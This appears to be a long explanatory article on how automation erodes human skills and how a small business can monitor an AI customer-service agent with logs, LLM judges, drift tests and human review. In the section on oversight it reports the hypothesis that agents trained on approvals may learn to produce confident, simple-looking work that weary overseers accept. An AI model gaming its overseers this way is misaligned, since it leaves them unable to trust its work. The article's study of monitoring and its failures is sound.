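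Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because they all learn to fly by hand and then let automation do most of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with various systems switched off. Their ability to read the instruments and steer was mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without any of the aids.

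The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing with no significant navigation error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

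The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

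Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but they had trouble working out what had caused the strange reading. A deployer faces the same step when deciding whether the model, the policy page or the shop's own code is to blame. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling readings did no better than the others, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

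Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' strong initial training. A 1971 experiment they cite tested pilots after training them and again after keeping them from flying for four months. It found the same pattern, with hand-eye skills holding up and cognitive skills deteriorating. The 2014 pilots also worked without advice from a copilot, who would normally catch some of these errors.

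The more often pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The correlation fits that idea, but it would also appear if easily distracted people simply made more mistakes in a simulator.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. The tool was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months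 before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

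Nobody knows how many adenomas the endoscopists missed, so these percentages, unlike a detection rate, also depend on how many patients had an adenoma to find. The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

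Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubted that anyone with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested the doctors might only have changed their habits. If so, they could presumably change them back. Detection rates also fell most at the centres that started with the highest ones, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

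Another result from the study supports these doubts. With AI in the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because their unaided comparison groups had already lost some skill. But a busier clinic, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower both later figures.

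### What happened when the tool was taken away

A Norwegian trial tested whether the effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

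The six experienced endoscopists found such a growth in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither skill loss nor lasting learning.

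The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, but the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The Norwegian finding of no deskilling is also uncertain. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a growth ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. A 24% fall in the odds would lower a rate of 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did very few examinations in the last phase, so their result is less certain too.

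A longer study is consistent with the Norwegian one. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, among 53 endoscopists over three years, those with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. However, three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a modest loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study.

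Outside medicine, the clearest case of skill loss involves software without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes Tapani Rinta-Kahila's study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Staff at a bicycle shop that leaves its returns to an agent for ten years might likewise forget how to process them.

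### Fifty-two engineers and an unfamiliar library

The evidence on newcomers is stronger, because researchers can assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

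The engineers who had used AI scored an average of 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which required finding and explaining an error in code. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both researchers work at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the company had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

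The engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts that the quiz covered, and had to resolve them alone. Anthropic's account suggests that this is how they learned to debug.

The engineers who had AI used it in quite different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of these engineers into six groups.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
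|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Using AI seems to have lowered scores substantially when people used it to avoid the work, but not when they used it to understand the code.

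That conclusion should be treated cautiously because the engineers chose how to use the AI. Those who already grasped the concepts could ask good questions about them, while those who were lost probably had to keep asking the AI to fix errors. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people. Random assignment supports the overall gap of 17 points, but not the differences between the six groups.

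The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 programming students immediately after a task and again two days later. Students with AI did better on the task than those without it (89% against 69%) but worse on the first quiz (41% against 53%) and the second (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot very little between the quizzes, so the students with AI knew less two days later because they had learned less to begin with, which makes this a skill that never formed. They also spent less time on the exercise, an average of 16 minutes against 24, which may account for some of the gap.

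*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. How much they had reasoned independently while help was available predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for it. This agrees with the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, though this experiment used puzzles and a simulated assistant.

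### When help does no harm

The design of the tool can matter as much as the habits of its user. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot that would supply answers, an AI tutor that encouraged them to work on the problem, or no AI assistant. Practice scores rose by 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor.

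In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so the tutor prevented the harm, but its large improvement in practice scores did not carry over to work the students did alone. A manager who judged either tool by the assisted work would have badly overestimated how much the students had learned.

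Some workers do seem to learn from AI. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 human customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with the largest gains among newer and less skilled workers. During outages, workers who had used the assistant kept some of their gains. The outages weren't a planned test of skill, and all the workers were at one firm. Still, of these studies, this one is the closest to the bicycle shop's work, and its result is encouraging.

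Trainee doctors may also benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to those trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on quality measures when working independently, but the study covered only six people.

Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain why the results differ. A support worker adapts a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and then takes the next call, whereas a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. No experiment has compared these explanations directly.

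Most of this evidence covers minutes or days, and the longer studies are less rigorous. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The students chose whether to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Another study ran for several weeks and found that people's accuracy on new questions fell, but it had no comparison group without AI. A third, from 2024, found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning after the AI help ended.

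Nobody seems to have published a study that follows professional programmers or deployers for months and measures how well they detect errors unaided at the start and the end.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues make the pessimistic case that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that a person who approves an agent's work has fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or solve problems, so the person's judgment weakens and they approve work more easily. If a developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple-looking plans that a tired person will accept, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

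They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. An agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way, and they argue that keeping track of such a plan is much harder than judging a page returned by a search engine.

The studies support part of this argument, finding that people who let AI do unfamiliar work learn less about it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may never develop the basic skills they would need to take over, and this is the most convincing part of their case as it applies to deployers.

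The evidence that oversight itself harms skills is much weaker. Testing that would require comparing people who supervise an agent for months with similar people who do the work by hand. The Polish endoscopists used an aid but did their own examinations throughout. Most of Shen and Tamkin's low scorers had handed their coding to the AI, and there is no sign that carefully checking its code lowered anyone's score. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't measure whether they would miss an error.

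Some results suggest that overseers can keep or even improve their skills. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at overseeing an agent within one session, after seeing their first results. The pilots' results suggest that active monitoring might preserve skill, and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss after their period of using AI. Perhaps overseers lose skill when they are inattentive or never learn whether they were right. That would be a serious problem because many deployers get very little feedback, but better feedback could then help.

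As for the feedback loop through training, Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not measure it.

### Nobody reads machine code any more

A programmer might reply that losing skills is a normal part of progress. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Today programmers write in more readable languages, and a compiler translates their work into machine code that most of them could not read. Software did not get worse as a result, and hardly anyone would want to go back to writing machine code.

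van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the Polish study, make a similar argument with calculators and autopilots as their examples. They call the process "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts. An endoscopist who spends less effort on spotting growths might spend more on exposing hidden areas of the bowel. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers called their own study "hypothesis-generating", so they don't claim to have settled the matter.

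The comparison with compilers works well for some knowledge. The shop's programmers cannot see a rented model's parameters, so they lose little by not knowing how to interpret them. Specialists still have to understand the lower level, as Anthropic's engineers did when they traced the compiler bug that had spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025. Most people could do without that knowledge, as long as they noticed and reported the symptoms.

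The comparison with compilers fails for the agent's answers. A programming language has rules that fix what each statement means, so a compiler translates it either correctly or incorrectly. No such rules fix the meaning of an instruction to "be generous about returns", and a model may interpret it differently from one conversation to the next. Programmers who use a compiler also still read and test the source code they wrote. Those who accept an agent's code unread have stopped working at the source-code level too, and they have no reliable lower layer to trust instead.

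Van de Sande and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They write that skill reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". The bicycle shop could cope with an absent agent by answering its email by hand for a day, but a misleading agent is harder to deal with because the staff have to recognise the problem before they can take over.

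### Which knowledge a deployer needs

To spot a failure, a deployer could draw on knowledge of how models work internally, how to evaluate them, and the field in which the product is used.

The case for teaching deployers about model internals is the weakest. Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that users need to understand exactly how generative models work and what their limits are. That is an expert's opinion, and none of the studies here tests whether such knowledge raises anyone's detection rate. A deployer who rents a model also can't apply much of it. Knowing how models tend to behave is more useful. A programmer who has heard of sycophancy can test the agent for it without knowing how training produced it.

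The evidence for knowledge of evaluation is better, though mostly indirect. The computer scientists who compared versions of GPT-4 in 2023 were misled by their own test, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved mainly because they checked more skilfully. The pilots noticed the fault and failed only at the next step, comparing their altimeters. In each case people knew the subject but had trouble with the checking. The programmers' quick improvement also suggests that people can learn some of this skill in an afternoon, although nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

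The evidence is most direct for domain knowledge. Skilled Python programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Shen and Tamkin's engineers could all program, but those who hadn't learned Trio's concepts were worse at finding errors in Trio code. Mitchell and colleagues likewise point out that experts rely too much on AI just outside their field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar language. Such a developer may not realise that their expertise doesn't cover the new language.

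AI can mislead even people who know the field. In another study that Tsipursky describes, 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks of a kind they knew how to do. On a problem the researchers chose because the AI would handle it badly, those who used AI were less likely to find the right answer than those who worked without it.

A small deployer with little time would therefore do best to have someone who knows the product's field judge the model's answers, and to teach that person some evaluation method. Its programmers can leave most of the model's internals to the provider.

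Domain knowledge is also the kind the shop's agent is most likely to erode. The support workers who kept their gains during outages had been talking to customers every day, with the AI suggesting replies. The shop's agent handles whole conversations alone, so the staff don't get to practice or see how customers react. The employee who reads the log can draw on years of answering customers' questions. A colleague hired after the agent arrived could read the same returns policy, but might not know that customers often call the brake pads "worn" when they have ordered the wrong size.

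## Automated monitoring and AI help with checking

An employee hired after the shop adopted the agent may not know the customers well, but software could still point her to the conversations that need review. Automated checks can cover all 1,000 of the shop's monthly conversations without fatigue, but they can also break in ways that hide problems while appearing to work.

### Five parts of a monitoring set-up

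Suppose the shop's programmers build a fairly ordinary monitoring setup. The table lists each part, a failure it would catch, and a way it could fail unnoticed.

| Part | A failure it would catch | How it could fail unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every conversation | The agent says it issued a refund, but the payment records show none | It omits the policy page that the search function retrieved |
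| Fixed test questions | The agent answers "60 days" after a programmer edits its instructions | No question covers what customers have started to ask |
| Automated judge, a model that grades the agent's replies | The agent promises 60 days to an ordinary customer | The judge's provider updates it, and it becomes more lenient |
| Alerts | Failed requests or low grades suddenly increase | A fault that affects only helmets barely moves the overall average |
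| Samples read by staff | A kind of failure that nobody thought to test for | The reader misses it, or the sample doesn't contain it |

The checks on real conversations depend on the log, although logging alone doesn't detect failures. For example, comparing refund claims with payment records requires a complete log but no model. If the logging software stops recording some conversations, the shop detects fewer failures, which looks like an improvement. The shop should therefore also check that the number of logged conversations matches the number that took place. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that the memory systems of AI agents may not record enough to reconstruct an incident, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

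The programmers should rerun the test questions after every change they make, and also on a schedule, because the provider can change the model without telling them. Fixed questions are good at catching old failures that return but poor at catching new ones, and a steady score can be misleading. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. No standard measure in that study detected more than two of seven kinds of failure.

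The Good-Turing estimator, published in 1953, gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next case will contain an unfamiliar kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. If the shop reads 300 conversations and five kinds of failure each turn up once, that chance is about 5/300, or 1.7%. The basic formula doesn't account for a tester who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) derives an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often the tester looks. In its simplest form, the method needs test cases that resemble real use, so it would help the shop more with old customer messages than with questions its programmers made up.

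### When the checker is also a model

To set up an automated judge, the programmers would give a model each conversation, the returns policy and a question such as "Does the reply agree with the policy?" Some judges are good at this kind of work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' and people's verdicts on whether agents had completed tasks on a phone. The best judge was 90.9% accurate, and its estimates of 24 agents' success rates had a 0.97 correlation with the human estimates.

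Such a judge could help the shop choose between two models, but most of its flags would be wrong because failures are rare. If the judge is right 90.9% of the time on both faulty and sound conversations, and 10 of the month's 1,000 are faulty, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag 90 others. A manager who counted every flag as a failure would think that almost 10% of conversations had failed, when only 1% had.

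The manager can correct for this if they know the judge's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*. If the judge flags a share *q* of conversations, the true failure rate is (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). Here that is (0.0992 − 0.091)/(0.909 − 0.091), or 1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the false-alarm rate is 9.5% rather than 9.1%, the same flags imply a failure rate of about 0.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates, and reports that most existing systems either treat a judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

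Judges also make characteristic mistakes. *OmniStepBench* (2026) describes 143 cases in which a judge gave an agent credit that the record of its actions didn't support, often because the judge mistook plausible text for completed work. Sometimes the judge credited text that only looked like a tool call, a mistake that occurred only with models running on local machines. Judges of models reached through an API had other problems, such as giving credit to runs that had timed out. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting disrupted judges' verdicts more than changes in meaning did. On long agent transcripts, some judges missed subtle violations and others penalised transcripts that the researchers had corrected.

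The software that reads a judge's verdict can also fail. If the judge writes "mostly correct" when the software expects "yes" or "no", the software might record a pass by default. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore counts this fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability, along with its accuracy and biases.

Since the judge is usually a rented model itself, a fall in the agent's grades may mean that the agent got worse or that the judge became stricter. To tell which, Li (2026) proposes in *Who Drifted* that people grade a fixed set of examples once and that the current judge keep regrading them alongside its normal work. The examples never change, so a lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge. If only the grades of new conversations fall, the agent is the more likely cause.

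The usual test for a shift checks for a change at the 5% significance level whenever a new grade arrives. When Li ran it on data in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs, because each check was another chance to be wrong. Li's own test works like a gambler who starts with €1 and keeps betting that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts.

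Li tested the method on two real changes. When a newer model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When a stricter grading prompt lowered the scores of new conversations as well, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade everything, or 21% in a less sensitive version.

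Li also found that an overall average can hide a drop in quality confined to one topic. In a partly simulated test of such a drop, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately did, on the same budget. The bicycle shop would benefit from tracking brake pads, helmets and refunds separately.

### What Microsoft's monitors missed

The best evidence on how monitoring works in practice comes from a provider. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%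 of incidents.

The AI services' monitors were also less precise, with 11.0% of their alarms false, compared with 3.8% in other services. People's reports about the AI services were false less often (6.6%), but more often had to be reassigned to a different team (14.3%, compared with 9.3% for the monitors' alarms). Incidents that people reported also took longer to fix, partly because automated alarms often came with diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide.

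The monitors had particular trouble with wrong answers. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 14.5% involved what they call invalid inference, in which the service returns a bad result without an error. Users often found these incidents first. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour, and a monitor like this would count a fluent wrong answer as a success.

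Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systematic gaps in automated monitoring. The figure may partly reflect how new the services were. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Monitors may have improved a good deal since early 2024. The records also leave out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed, so the figure is not a detection rate.

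The shop also differs from Microsoft in having only about 1.4 conversations an hour, so a single failure would exceed a 4% hourly limit. It could measure failures over a week instead, but a warning might then arrive several days late. However, the shop's customers would be among the "people" in a study like this one, since they are often the first to see a wrong answer.

A simple check might have caught the error made by Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because no such policy existed. Bajaj points out that nothing in the system compared the chatbot's claims with the policy before the passenger saw them, and calls this kind of gap incidental because the airline already had the information it needed to detect the error. A structural gap is worse because no available signal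 would reveal the failure.

Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and includes only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, and one of its failure categories is silent by definition.

Reading a random sample of conversations is the shop's main protection against failures that no monitor is designed to detect, although finding no failures in a sample of 100 can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%.

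### Does AI help people check?

The shop could also show the judge's opinion to the employee who reads the conversations. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind of help on safety tasks, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Participants had to decide, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an agent's actions were suspicious. Three people answered each question in each of three conditions, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among the three people counted as the human verdict.

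In one condition, people worked unaided. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in answers where its confidence was high, which people could edit.

| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
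| Possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% unaided, 61.7% aided | 36.7% unaided, 20.6% aided | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% unaided, 64.5% aided | 36.2% unaided, 21.8% aided | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. On those, its help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points, which added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy. On the other 34.7%, people's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points. People became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the main reason to have them check, and a deployer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this.

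The reasons given for the possible answers seem to have persuaded people even when the reasons were wrong. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the correct one was also on the list, people who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. In one conversation, an AI gave a user a statistic that assumed he was male, then said it had no information about his gender. All three unaided participants recognised the deception. Sonnet's list described the second statement as truthful, and two of the three participants who saw the list agreed.

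People often had little left to work out on the smaller questions. Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers in the cultural knowledge dataset.

The effect of help varied widely between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, where unaided people did badly and the models did well. But Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps because Sonnet could not search the web. On unsafe plans for a household robot, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. People often took longer with help, and taking much longer did not reliably lead to better answers.

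These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that participants were randomly assigned to them, so the groups may have differed. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. The 416 participants were paid online workers with no special knowledge of the tasks. An employee who knows the shop's returns policy might resist a wrong suggestion about it more easily, although that can't be confirmed from this study.

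The researchers' own software had a measurement error that initially went unnoticed. On the cultural questions, it discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from people who had Gemini's help. This error produced most of Gemini's apparent benefit on those questions until the researchers found and corrected it.

### Why combining people and AI added so little

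Shi and colleagues also tried to combine the AI's answers with people's. The table shows how often Sonnet and the unaided participants were right, as shares of all questions.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

If someone could always choose the right answer when either the person or Sonnet had it, accuracy would reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. Sonnet's help would lower this ceiling, because people who received it corrected only 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, or about 7.1% of all questions. Even perfect selection would then reach only about 72.4%.

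Always choosing the correct answer requires knowing whether the person or Sonnet is right, and the available signals are weak. One was right and the other wrong on 28.2% of the questions, with only Sonnet right on 15.5% and only the person right on 12.7%. A rule that replaces some of Sonnet's answers with human ones helps only if it picks more questions where only the person was right than questions where only Sonnet was.

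Most of the rules relied on confidence. When one correct and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% when agreement among the three people was used as the measure of confidence. Rescaling the confidence scores made them more accurate on average but did not necessarily make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

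Confidence is least useful when a model is consistently wrong. Some of the rules compared the level of agreement among five answers from the model with the level of agreement among the three people, and kept the model's answer in a tie. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, so these rules kept the wrong answer. Another rule always chose Gemini's answer and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

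Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Rules did help in some cases. For example, on the questions set aside for testing, the simplest rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%, but perfect selection would have reached 79.1%.

The earlier *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) was more encouraging. It found that combining human and AI fact-checks according to the AI's confidence worked better than either alone. Jain also led the 2026 project, so the results probably differ because of the tasks rather than the researchers' enthusiasm for the idea. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. A simple rule might work better on an easier task, such as checking a return period against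 a one-page policy.

### Getting people to judge for themselves

Jain and colleagues also tested what an assistant should show. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence. The shop could apply this by highlighting the agent's promise and the matching line of the policy without showing the judge's opinion.

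Another option is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can continue. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, such designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In the shop, an employee would write "30 days, so this promise is wrong" before seeing the judge's verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest this design for future work but didn't test it.

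These designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing designs may have made automation bias worse. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

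People checking an agent's work often have to judge a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

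People in the assumptions group accepted faulty work significantly less often than those in the "what if" group, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. None of the designs noticeably increased mental effort. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt. These results weaken the paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt worked best. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, so a deployer who chose a design by asking its staff might well have chosen the wrong one.

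Feedback has a clearer effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. An employee who never learns whether the judge's flags were right may therefore keep trusting a bad judge. The shop can check flags about refunds against its payment records and tell her the result, but it may never find out for certain whether advice about worn brake pads was right.

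### Could better monitors replace people?

A deployer might reasonably ask why people should check at all when an AI judge could do it. At the prices Li measured, a strong judge costs about $0.0016 for a short item, so grading 1,000 short conversations would cost less than $2. Paying an employee to grade them would cost about €1,000. The judge would also check every conversation equally thoroughly, and it can improve whenever its provider releases a better model.

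People aren't very good checkers either. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet alone did better than the vote of three unaided people, and adding people's answers to Sonnet's barely helped. Anthropic's automated check also stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did, though the conditions may have differed. Monitors may already be better than people at catching failures that someone can define in advance.

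The main objection is that the monitor and the agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose the policy says that customers have 30 days to return goods, or 60 if the goods are faulty. An agent that overlooks the condition promises everyone 60 days, and a monitor that misreads the policy in the same way approves the answer. Adding monitors helps less if they share blind spots. If three monitors each miss 10% of failures independently, all three miss the same failure in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss at least 50 in 1,000.

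Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. If that continues, a better monitor will miss fewer failures, but the agent and other monitors may also miss a larger share of the failures it misses.

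Using an AI judge from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. This differs from the 2025 finding about developers, possibly because one study used multiple-choice questions and the other used judgements about which of two answers was better.

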